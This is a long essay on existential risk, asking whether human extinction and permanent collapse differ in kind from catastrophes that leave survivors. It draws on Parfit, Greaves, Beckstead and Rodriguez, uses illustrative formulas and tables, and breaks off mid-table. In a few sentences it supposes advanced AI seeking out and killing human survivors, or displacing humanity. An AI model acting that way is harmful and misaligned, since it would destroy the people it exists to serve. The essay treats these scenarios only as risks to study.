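# Are extinction and permanent collapse different in kind from partial losses?

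## The claim that losses jump near extinction

A global catastrophe, such as a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, does grave damage to human life across the world. After one that killed most of humanity, the survivors might rebuild an industrial civilisation, live on without ever regaining one, or die out. Researchers disagree about how these prospects change as the death toll rises. Some think that a catastrophe would do little to the long-term future if even a small part of humanity survived, so nearly all of the loss comes when the last people die. Others think that much of the future may be lost long before that, because the survivors could fail to rebuild or could rebuild something worse. If nearly all the loss comes with extinction, people who want to protect the long-term future should worry almost entirely about the few events that could kill everyone. Otherwise, they should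 also worry about events such as a war that leaves a billion people alive.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for a jump comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills all of it. Peace is clearly the best of these and the 100% war the worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and the 100% war. He thought most people would choose the first, but he held that the second is "very much greater".

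Parfit's reason is that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The 100% war would prevent all the rest. Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the enormous reduction in the total happiness possible. Other people care little about total happiness and a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would object because the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries.

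So the judgement does not depend on a single theory of value, but it does depend on minding the absence of people who would otherwise have existed, and some ethical views do not count that absence as a loss. In a later article Parfit (2017) discussed principles on which an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for somebody. If they are right, a generation that ended human history by choosing to have no children would do nothing wrong. He thought these principles "deeply mistaken", but not obviously so. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions further grounds for doubt. Some people give reducing suffering strong priority over increasing happiness, and some think that humans do so much harm to other species that early human extinction would be a net gain. Someone who counts only the harm to people alive at the time will find the 99% war appalling and the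 100% war only slightly worse, because it adds about one per cent more deaths.

Parfit was right that most people judge the first step to be the larger, at least in the surveys that psychologists have since run. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, presented his three outcomes to British and American adults, but with 80% dead in the middle case instead of 99%. This change should have favoured Parfit's own view, since the last step now kills 20% of humanity instead of 1%. Even so, among respondents who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American one judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the larger. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% and 67% when they also described a very long future, better than the present in every way.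 When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, the share rose to 47% in the British sample and 29% in the American one, though the American rise was not statistically significant. Without a prompt, most respondents seem to have been thinking about the victims. More recent surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of American and Chinese respondents would call extinction within a century a bad outcome, but did not repeat the three-way comparison.

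Parfit compared the few thousand years of civilisation so far with "all of the rest of this history", which he thought the 100% war would destroy and the 99% war would not. This is true only if the surviving 1% go on to have such a history, a premise that deserves more attention than it gets. Parfit gave no argument for it, and the survey questions about the long term told respondents that humanity could recover. Matthew Rendall, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate that the 100% war would be "something like a million times worse" than the 99% war, but a ratio that large requires recovery to be almost certain. Even if we settled the question of value, which is how bad extinction would be when the alternative is recovery, we would still need evidence about agriculture, disease, metallurgy and politics to estimate how likely recovery is after 99% of people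 have died.

### Collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

Here, *civilisational collapse* means a worldwide failure, lasting months or longer, of the systems that supply food, water, power, transport and government. *Recovery* is the later return of industrial technology, and does not imply a good long-term future. In a *permanent collapse*, humans survive but never regain industrial civilisation. *Extinction* means that no humans remain, although some forecasting surveys also count a very small number of survivors as extinction.

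*Existential catastrophe* is a wider category. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. He contrasted these risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover, and his examples of the endurable kind were grim: a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. (His Maxipok rule, which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe, relies on the same division.)

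Greaves proposes measuring the loss of humanity's potential by expected value, the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes more than some large fraction of the expected value that humanity's immediate and painless extinction would remove. She suggests that the fraction might be 90%, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. She rejects defining humanity's potential as the best future that is still possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a worldwide totalitarian regime that will very probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still open, yet it would be odd to deny that something existentially terrible has happened.

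This makes extinction a unit for measuring losses. An event that destroys a third of the expected value of the future counts as a loss of a third of a unit, whether or not it kills anyone. Greaves says a war or pandemic could come close to a full unit if it leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. On her account, such a war can also be an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even though the survivors might still recover, provided their chance of recovery is low enough.

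### What "different in kind" can mean

People who say that extinction differs in kind from lesser losses may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

People who claim that losses jump near extinction may be making a point about definitions. If there are no survivors, there is no human future, and no observation could show otherwise. But we can't infer from this how the prospects change as the number of survivors falls from a billion to a million to a thousand, or even that there is a large drop at the end. Ten survivors scattered over five continents would have almost no future to lose, so their deaths would barely change what we should expect of the centuries to come. Greaves's fraction also creates a step by definition. With a cut-off of 50%, an event that destroys 51% of expected value is an existential catastrophe and an event that destroys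 49% is not, although the two are almost equally bad.

Or they may mean a causal threshold, a narrow range of damage over which the chance of a permanent outcome rises steeply. This is an empirical claim and could be false. It might hold because people in a population below a certain size cannot find enough unrelated partners, or because a population below some other size, surely much larger, cannot keep a steelworks running. The thresholds for extinction and permanent collapse, if both exist, may be far apart.

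Finally, they may mean that extinction is irreversible. This is true for all practical purposes, and a permanent collapse is irreversible by definition. But irreversible outcomes don't have to arrive suddenly. The chance of one could rise from 1% to 2% to 3% as the damage grows, with no threshold. Crossing a threshold can also do no lasting harm. An electricity grid, for example, may fail all at once and be working again in a week. Nor can anyone who lives through a collapse be certain that it is permanent, just as the subjects of Greaves's dictatorship can't be certain that it will last. Irreversibility is a good reason to fear extinction, but it is no reason to think that a catastrophe with a million survivors is safe.

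### Expected loss and the number of survivors

A simple formula keeps these claims apart. Suppose that *s* people survive a catastrophe. Let *E* be the chance that they, or their descendants, later go extinct as a result. Let *C* be the chance that they avoid extinction but remain in permanent collapse. And let *w* be the share of future value that is lost even if civilisation recovers, perhaps because the rebuilt world has worse institutions or a greater chance of destroying itself. All three depend on *s*. Extinction costs one unit. If permanent collapse counts as a near-total loss, and we round it up to one unit as well, the expected loss is

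*L* = *E* + *C* + (1 − *E* − *C*)*w*

The last term covers the case in which the survivors recover, which has probability 1 − *E* − *C*. The rounding is disputable, since farmers and herders who lived on for hundreds of thousands of years would have lives of some value. Anyone who values their future at a fifth of the original one should multiply *C* by 0.8. The value of *w* can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It would be negative if the second civilisation turned out wiser than the first, and greater than 1 if its future were worse than no future at all. The formula leaves out the deaths in the catastrophe itself, which Parfit considered a small loss compared with the future, but which make up nearly all of the loss on the views he rejected.

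Suppose, using invented numbers, that after some war *E* is 0.1%, *C* is 10% and *w* is 5%. The chance of recovery is then 89.9%, and 5% of that is about 4.5%. Adding the three parts gives an *L* of about 14.6% of a unit of extinction. Permanent collapse accounts for roughly two thirds of this total and later extinction for less than a hundredth, so an analyst who asked only whether the war could end the species would miss nearly all of the loss.

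In Parfit's comparison, the step from peace to the war is a loss of *L*, and the step from the war to extinction is a further loss of 1 − *L*. The second step is larger whenever *L* is below a half. On the invented numbers it is nearly six times as large, so Parfit's ranking holds, but the margin is far smaller than the one Rendall cites. A ratio of a million would require *L* to be around one in a million, which means near-certain recovery and a rebuilt world almost exactly as promising as the old one. Raising *C* to 48% while keeping *E* and *w* fixed reverses the ranking. *L* is then about 51%, so the step from peace to the war is the larger one, and the war passes Greaves's 50% cut-off but not the 90% one.

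If *L* jumps at some number of survivors, at least one of *E*, *C* and *w* has to jump there too. This helps in assessing a claimed jump, because each of the three has its own causes and evidence.

### Percentages hide the survivors

How abrupt a jump looks also depends on the scale. Discussions of catastrophe usually give the share of people killed, but the survivors' prospects depend on how many people are left. The table starts from a world of 8 billion, and each row leaves a tenth as many people as the row above. The figures in the last column are invented, by assuming that the chance of a permanent outcome, *E* + *C*, rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold fall in survivors.

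| Share killed | Survivors | Chance of a permanent outcome (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 billion | 0% |
| 90% | 800 million | 10% |
| 99% | 80 million | 20% |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 30% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 40% |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 60% |

The risk rises by the same amount from each row to the next. Plotted against the share killed, however, the same figures show a long, nearly flat stretch and then a steep rise. The first 90 percentage points of deaths add 10 points of risk, while the final percentage point, from 99% to 100%, adds 80. The line is a hundred times as steep between 99% and 99.9% as it is between 0% and 90%. It has this shape even though, by construction, nothing special happens at any particular number of survivors.

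The two scales suit different purposes. The share killed is a sensible measure of the immediate harm. The logarithm of the number of survivors, which falls by the same amount in each row, seems a better guide to what they could do next, since 800,000 people and 8,000 people are in very different positions but the percentages killed, 99.99% and 99.9999%, look alike. The logarithm also shows how much killing lies between the rows. To reduce 8 billion people to 8,000, a catastrophe has to kill nine in ten of those remaining, six times over. Parfit's 99% war, fought today, would stop after two of these rounds, leaving about as many people as now live in Germany. The 80% catastrophe in the survey by Schubert and colleagues would leave 1.6 billion, roughly the population of the world in 1900.

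A real causal threshold would still show up after the change of scale. If the chance of dying out were 10% with 80,000 survivors and 90% with 8,000, the curve would be steep on either scale, and there would have to be a reason why a population in that range stops being able to sustain itself.

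## Two views of catastrophes that leave survivors

People who agree with Parfit about the value of the future still disagree about whether to prepare almost entirely for extinction or also for catastrophes that leave survivors. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), first published on the GiveWell blog, the philosopher Nick Beckstead described both positions and argued for preparing for both kinds of event. At the time, he worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

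Beckstead sorted catastrophes by how many people they kill. A *level 1 event* is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic. A *level 2 event* ends in human extinction. He called his own strategy a "dual focus" and the one he opposed a "level 2 focus", or more plainly, an *extinction focus*. He associated the extinction focus with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The label fits some people in these groups only loosely. Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, counts permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe, so the label fits him only if he also thinks that survivors would nearly always recover.

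### The case for an extinction focus

The case begins with how much we could lose. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and we would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling it. (His estimate for simulated minds is about 10²⁹ lives a second.) These figures seem to imply that a utilitarian should put speeding up technology ahead of almost everything else.

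Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because the time available is so long. Suppose a civilisation has *T* years ahead of it and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years then loses *d*/*T* of the total value. One extra percentage point of extinction risk loses 1% of the total in expectation, so it is as bad as a delay of *T*/100 years. If *T* is a billion, that is 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million years.

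A collapse followed by a full recovery is also a delay. If a nuclear war set civilisation back by a thousand years and did no other lasting damage, it would remove a millionth of a billion-year future. Rendall's ratio of a million would be correct for a loss of that size. Even a setback of 100,000 years would remove only 0.01 per cent of that future.

This arithmetic does not apply to a utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom thought that, on this view, extinction would be comparable to other great tragedies such as world poverty. He thought delay could also be very bad, if faster progress would let some people now alive share in the benefits of settling space.

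The case for focusing on extinction also depends on what happens to survivors. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought people were already set up for "a species-preserving number of humans to survive" most disasters, including nuclear war, superviruses, supervolcano eruptions and many asteroid impacts. He gave the example of bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. He made an exception for advanced AI, which might seek out the survivors. *Extinction of the human species* similarly says that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit.

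Muehlhauser's statement is about survival, and a few thousand people in bunkers would satisfy it. Showing that their descendants would rebuild takes a further argument. The best one is probably that they would have a very long time to try. If a surviving farming population had only a 1% chance (an invented figure) of starting an industrial revolution in any given century, the chance that it never did so in 100,000 years would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. On these assumptions, recovery is close to certain and almost nothing is lost by waiting for it.

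But the calculation assumes that each century offers an independent and equal chance of recovery. If the survivors lacked something essential, such as fuel they could reach, the chance might be close to zero in every century, and waiting longer would not help. The length of time available is therefore a strong reason to expect survivors to outlast temporary obstacles, such as bad rulers, but only a weak reason to expect them to overcome lasting ones.

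Another argument for focusing on extinction is that its long-term effects are easier to predict. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson 2026) notes that the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. This troubles longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very distant future, because it is hard to name anything we could do now that would predictably matter in a trillion years. Extinction seems to be a clear exception. A war that killed everyone would still matter at any later date, even though a war that ruined several generations might have no lasting effects that anyone could have foreseen. Hutchinson is less confident of this contrast than she used to be and now gives somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction.

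Ben Millwood, replying to her, pointed out that preventing extinction has an enormous long-run effect only if the risk is high now and later becomes permanently very low. Otherwise we only postpone extinction. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, humanity could expect to last about a thousand years, which is not a vast future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a reasonable answer, which is that we could give a probability of 5% or 10% to something that ensures our long-term survival, such as a benign world authority or the settlement of space. A 5% chance of another billion years adds 50 million years to the expected future, so we can be quite pessimistic and still think that extinction would destroy something vast.

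Millwood's other point is harder to reconcile with a focus on extinction. If settling space made humanity safe from extinction, it might make ideas and social structures, including bad ones, equally safe. Extinction would then be one of several lasting losses. He acknowledged that someone could still reasonably think survival is easier to lock in than anything else.

### Would extinction be final?

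The case so far assumes that nothing else on Earth would build a civilisation if humans died out. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts this. In another reply to Hutchinson, he wrote that if a biological catastrophe killed all humans, technologically capable life would probably evolve again while the Earth remained habitable. Partly for this reason, he gave a probability below 1% that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He also expects that an AI that displaced humans would spread by itself. He gave a probability above 50% that an event by 2100 will meaningfully change the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation, and said the figure would be somewhat lower for changes we could predict.

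Anyone who thinks that delay does little harm should take this suggestion seriously. If a new species needed 100 million years to build a civilisation, and the stars stayed usable for 10 billion, the wait would take up 1% of the available time. The reasoning that makes a thousand-year collapse look trivial also makes the gap between two intelligent species look small.

The important questions then are how likely a successor is and how good its civilisation would be. We know of only one technological species, and we can infer little from it about how often such species appear, since nobody could ask the question on a planet where none had. The cause of extinction also matters, because a disease that killed only humans would leave the other apes and most large-brained mammals, whereas after a disaster that destroyed most complex animals, far more would have to evolve again. One reader asked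 whether MacAskill had allowed for mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which could kill many animals and plants as well as people.

Someone attached to specifically human relationships and achievements would give little weight to a successor's civilisation. An impartial concern for welfare gives no obvious reason to expect that civilisation to be much better or worse than ours. Greaves thinks human extinction would plausibly be a massive catastrophe even from an impartial point of view, and even if other species survived. That seems right unless a good successor is almost certain to follow.

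Suppose there is a 50% chance of a successor species, and that its future would be worth 80% as much as ours. Extinction would then destroy 60% of the value ahead instead of all of it. A rebuilt civilisation that was 10% worse than the original would still lose 10% of that value, so its loss would be a sixth as bad as extinction instead of a tenth. Permanent collapse would not look worse relative to extinction in the same way, because another species could also evolve after the last farmers had died out. The possibility of successors therefore moderately weakens the case for focusing on extinction, by making a flawed recovery look worse in comparison. It would undermine that case altogether only if we were confident both that a successor would arrive and that its future would be good.

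### Beckstead's multiplication

Beckstead accepted, for the sake of argument, that the very long-term future outweighs everything else, but he denied that a catastrophe with survivors would leave that future almost unchanged.

He began by saying that he thought a level 1 event was much more likely than extinction for almost every danger he knew of, and he understood that most supporters of the extinction focus agreed. A pandemic, natural or engineered, is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. A nuclear war that severely disrupts civilisation is much more likely than one that leads to extinction through nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. He said the same of climate change and of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. His one possible exception was advanced AI.

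He then argued that civilisation might not fully recover from a level 1 event. He called the chance of this highly uncertain, but guessed that recovery was "significantly more likely than not". Even a modest chance of failed recovery can match the risk from extinction if the level 1 event is much more likely than extinction.

Beckstead gave no numbers for this comparison, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 0.1%, a level 1 event is ten times as likely, at 1%, and one level 1 event in ten leads to permanent failure. The risk of permanent failure through level 1 events is then 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, the same as the risk of extinction. In general, if level 1 events are *R* times as likely as extinction, the two risks are equal when the expected loss *L* after a level 1 event is 1/*R*. If level 1 events are a hundred times as likely, a 1% loss is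 enough. If the loss is one in a million, as it would be from a harmless thousand-year delay, level 1 events would have to be a million times as likely.

The great advantage of the dual focus in this debate is that it is compatible with a 90% or even 99% chance of full recovery. Bostrom's arithmetic also supports it, because by that arithmetic a 1% chance of permanent failure is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Anyone who accepts this has to be extremely confident of recovery before treating a collapse as a mere delay.

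However, this multiplication is weakened by how broad level 1 is. It includes both a catastrophe that kills 300 million people and one that kills 7.9 billion, and the milder ones are presumably far more common. Suppose again that level 1 events are ten times as likely as extinction, but that nine in ten of them are relatively mild and have an *L* of only 0.1%, while the rest kill nearly everyone and have an *L* of 20%. The combined risk from level 1 events is then about a fifth of the extinction risk, and the mild events contribute less than 5% of that combined risk. A funder with these beliefs should still care about catastrophes that leave survivors, but mainly about those that leave few.

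Beckstead's general argument for an *L* as high as 10%, or even 1%, was that nobody understands well enough why civilisation has done so well. Over the last few centuries, science, technology, living standards, democracy, religious tolerance and the equality of women have all advanced faster than ever before. When he asked historians whether this progress was inevitable, they disagreed. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable for a species that can pass knowledge down the generations, though he warned that most historians distrust claims of inevitability. Joel Mokyr thought that Europe's industrial revolution required an unusual scientific culture, and that without it no other country would ever have developed antibiotics or digital computers.

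Few historical cases test these views. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 3% to 5% of the world's population, and neither world war killed more than about 4%. The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid progress that a catastrophe might now interrupt. Colin Rust, commenting on the post at GiveWell, noted that historians usually credit the Black Death with helping the survivors in Western Europe, where wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that we may learn little from this about how a similar shock would affect a modern economy. Rust also observed that disasters cluster. The First World War arguably worsened the influenza and helped cause the Second World War, so these cases are not all independent.

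These considerations are a good reason to reject near-certainty about recovery, but a much weaker reason to choose any particular probability. Someone who doesn't know why a machine works should hesitate to say that it will survive a fall, but their ignorance doesn't show that the chance of breakage is 10% rather than 1%. Using 10% instead of 1% makes the result of the multiplication ten times larger.

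### How a catastrophe could damage the distant future

Beckstead also described specific ways a level 1 event could do permanent harm. He started with scientists' tacit knowledge, the innovative research skills that students learn from their teachers and cannot get from books alone. Progress may also require talented students, people who can turn discoveries into technologies, and institutions that support them. Innovative science is concentrated in fairly few places, so if a catastrophe hit those places especially hard, scientific progress might stall for decades or fall back to its pre-industrial pace.

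During such a stall, something else might cause human extinction. If the stall lasted long enough, even the low background rate of natural extinctions would become a significant risk. Weapons are a more immediate worry, because people can keep using and spreading existing technologies after they stop inventing new ones. An authoritarian regime might also take power and use advanced technology to keep it permanently.

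This *risky stall* challenges the claim that delay matters little. A delay of 500 years is a tiny share of a billion years, but humanity has to survive it. If the annual risk of extinction in that period were 0.1%, the extra exposure would reduce the expected future by about 39%. At 0.001% a year, the reduction would be about 0.5%. Bostrom's arithmetic comparing safety and speed is correct, but a collapse may both cause a delay and raise the risk.

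Beckstead's next mechanism was resource depletion. A civilisation that had stopped innovating could burn its remaining fossil fuels before it found substitutes, and climate change could build up for centuries without technological remedies. Both would make it harder to industrialise again. Stagnation might also be permanent, with scientific culture never returning and people never developing important technologies such as those needed to settle space.

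Social progress could also fail. Just as some societies reinforce openness, toleration and equality, others might reinforce very different values, and one set of values may more easily dominate everywhere as culture becomes more global. Such a civilisation could spread to other stars and still achieve much less than it might have. Beckstead was also concerned that an authoritarian regime with as much international influence as the United States had in 2015 could lead to many of the other dangers on his list.

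He also feared renewed war between states. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. If a catastrophe ended the long decline of violence between states while technology kept advancing, a later programme could be much more destructive, and its weapons would threaten a population already weakened by the first catastrophe. Finally, he worried about irrevocable technological mistakes, because some decisions about advanced AI, genetic enhancement or geoengineering may be permanent. He would rather these decisions were made by careful people in open societies than by less thoughtful people under a dictatorship in a violent world.

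In the earlier formula, the risky stall raises *E*, the chance of later extinction, while resource depletion and permanent stagnation raise *C*, the chance of permanent collapse. Harmful culture, authoritarian control, war and technological mistakes mostly raise *w*, the share of value lost even if civilisation recovers. The mechanisms that raise *w* can operate even if industry never collapses, so proof that industry always recovers would answer only part of Beckstead's case.

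Still, listing possible harms does not show how probable they are. Beckstead said he was speaking "very speculatively" about the consequences of a scientific stall, and several of his mechanisms conflict with one another. For instance, a world with permanent scientific stagnation is unlikely to build more dangerous biological weapons. We should also ask how many stories we could tell of the opposite kind.

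### Could a catastrophe improve our prospects?

Beckstead considered whether a catastrophe might serve as a warning shot, after which the survivors prepare properly for events that could cause extinction. He replied that people learn narrow lessons. Advocates of better defences against disease often invoke the 1918 influenza, for example, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann, in the comments at GiveWell, thought the example unfair, because the influenza was not a failure of global coordination and many future catastrophes would be. Survivors of such a failure might learn to cooperate. Beckstead answered that failures of coordination had probably contributed to many devastating wars, which had done little to help people cooperate over climate change.

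Some people think modern progress is harmful because of its effects on the environment, animals and traditional cultures, so they would welcome an interruption. Beckstead thought the benefits of progress clearly outweighed its harms, and expected people to be able to correct many of those harms with far less damage than a level 1 event would cause.

If a catastrophe set industry back further than science and social institutions, it might also give humanity more time to mature before building its most dangerous technologies. Beckstead doubted that this extra time would be worth much, because it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives, when nobody knows what work will be needed. He thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge was more reliably important. Mindermann pointed out that people and institutions can also improve with time, and that in the best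 case there might be a few hundred more years of social progress like the last few hundred. Beckstead accepted the point, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress, since it could damage whatever has driven both.

Beckstead's replies depend on a judgement about the present. He thought that conditions in 2015 were quite favourable by historical standards and that civilisation was likely to be reasonably well prepared for the dangers ahead, so a large shock could make things worse more easily than better. Someone with a lower opinion of the present would see less to lose. Hutchinson, for example, wrote in 2026 that American government was in a worse state than people might have expected at this point in the development of AI. Even so, only someone with a very bleak view of the present would expect better institutions from a world that had just lost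 hundreds of millions of people. Beckstead admitted that his overall verdict would be hard to justify formally. It seems more likely than not that he was right about its direction, but the possible benefits are a reason to put *w* lower than his list of harms alone would suggest.

### Total and marginal importance

Carl Shulman, who had reviewed a draft of the post, agreed that the combined long-run harm from level 1 events is often comparable to that from extinction events of the same type. But he distinguished a risk's total importance from its marginal value, the good that a little more work on it would do. Suppose that extinction-level pandemics and lesser pandemics each threaten 0.1% of the expected future. If the next $100 million could remove a tenth of the extinction risk but only a hundredth of the other, the money should go to preventing extinction, even though the two totals are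 equal.

Shulman suspected something like this. Most institutions give extinction no extra priority for its long-run effects, and there was almost no scientific literature on some of the worst cases, such as nuclear winter and the most extreme climate change, so the best opportunities might still be available. Beckstead replied that level 1 events were about as neglected. Work on engineered pandemics, for example, was scarce at both levels. Governments and philanthropists also already gave substantial attention to relations between the United States and Russia, the most likely source of a nuclear winter. He thought Shulman's point was strongest for shelters that would help humanity recover from what would otherwise be extinction, but his own earlier research had found limited scope for more work on them. Shulman accepted these points and agreed that neglect was only one of several factors.

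This exchange limits how far a funder can rely on either view. If Beckstead's multiplication is right, a strategy that ignores survivable catastrophes ignores a large part of the risk, but the multiplication cannot show how to divide a budget. Many measures also reduce both risks, since a measure that stops a pandemic early does so before anyone knows how many people it would have killed.

Coefficient Giving, Beckstead's former employer, still describes its work in terms of both levels. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, the page for its biosecurity fund, refers to risks "capable of derailing centuries of progress or even causing human extinction". *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause "severe or even irreversible harm" worldwide, and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Neither page renews the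 case for this dual focus or includes an argument about relative probabilities. The organisation has republished Beckstead's post with a note that some of the content may be outdated.

Its biosecurity team does concentrate on the severe end. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he put the chance of a biological catastrophe threatening human survival at 1% to 3%. The worst cases he plans for include the collapse of technological civilisation and the death of nearly everyone. If his figure is right and 10% of lesser biological catastrophes led to permanent failure, the lesser catastrophes would need a probability of 10% to 30% to pose an equal risk. That is possible, but a high estimate of extinction risk makes the dual focus harder to defend on Beckstead's grounds.

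### The facts in dispute

Beckstead granted his opponents' view of the future's value, so better evidence could in principle settle most of their disagreement. Part of the disagreement is about how quickly catastrophes become rarer as they become more severe. If events that kill 99% of people are hardly more common than events that kill everyone, survivable catastrophes add little to the total unless the survivors usually fail to recover.

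The remaining questions are about the survivors. We need to know whether small, scattered groups would last for many generations, and whether some causes of death would leave them worse off than others even if the same number survived. We also need to know whether a given loss of people would make industry break down and, if it did, whether anything would keep it from ever returning. A rebuilt civilisation might be more or less likely than ours to destroy itself. And if a catastrophe left people with worse values or institutions, its long-run harm would depend on whether these later improved, stayed the same or got worse.

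## Would scattered survivors die out?

Survivors of a catastrophe could still starve, kill one another or have too few children to replace themselves. The chance that they die out is the *E* in the formula for expected loss.

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the chance that scattered survivors would die out. The main attempt is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). She later joined the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

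Rodriguez asked whether a worldwide collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She left out the chance of the catastrophe itself, the chance of a second one, and the possibility that centuries of stagnation would end in extinction. She drew on popular books, academic papers, interviews with experts and rough calculations. The times she reported for each part add up to between 13 and 23 hours, including only about an hour on whether small groups would find one another and another hour on whether they would survive natural disasters. She called the work a first step, "not a final or decisive one", and her figures are best read as informed guesses.

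### Three catastrophes

In Rodriguez's first case, half of humanity dies, perhaps in a pandemic, but roads, power lines and the climate are unharmed. She doubted that civilisation would collapse everywhere with 4 billion people left, but asked what would happen if it did. The remaining supplies would support billions of people for somewhere between several months and a year. She expected violent competition to reduce the survivors to between 10 and 100 million, who could then live on what was left for between a year and a decade or more. She called this time the *grace period*, a term from Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding after a collapse. People who had never grown food could use it to learn how.

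Many people would not need to learn to farm. She estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who mainly eat what they grow. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest kept the land, seed and tools they needed, more than 50 million people could go on feeding themselves. One reader thought her figure of 10 to 100 million survivors was far too pessimistic, because a catastrophe that halves the population also doubles the good farmland available to each survivor.

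In the second case, a nuclear war and its aftermath kill 90% of people, wreck infrastructure and fill the upper atmosphere with smoke. In the models she consulted, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. The cold would last ten years at most. She thought farming would still be possible in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and Central Africa. She expected between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive, a wide range because such a famine is so poorly understood.

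The third case is a war with both nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000. The leftover food would spoil before so few people could eat it all. A greater danger is that they might be too scattered to have children with anyone but close relatives. Rodriguez calculated that survivors in bands of ten would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another band, while those in bands of a hundred would have to cross an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She thought rivers, roads and abandoned cities would draw people to the same places, and that signal fires, cars and radios would help them find each other. She expected droughts, storms and disease to cut the population to tens of thousands over the following decades, but probably not to zero.

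Rodriguez gave a probability range for each of her verbal judgements, and Grilo (2022) quotes these ranges in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure, severe cooling | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure, severe cooling | 10% to 30% |

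(At one point she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the third case. A reader pointed out that this must be a slip, since her summary and her final judgement both call it fairly unlikely.)

She also guessed that extinction becomes more likely than survival somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before counting any damage to infrastructure or the climate. On her figures, three tenfold reductions, from 800 million survivors to 800,000, raise the risk from a few per cent to perhaps 20%, and one or two more take it past 50%. The risk rises faster when there are fewer survivors, but she did not describe a sudden jump.

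### Counting groups

Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. If each of *n* groups has a chance *p* of dying out, regardless of what happens to the others, the chance that they all die out is *pⁿ*.

She applied this to a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves 8 million, and assumed, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The third column of the table gives the results. The last column adds a 1% chance of a disaster that kills every group at once, a complication she discussed but did not calculate.

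| Groups | People in each | Extinction if groups fail independently | Extinction with a 1% common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero | 1.0% |
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,000) | 1.03% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% | 92% |

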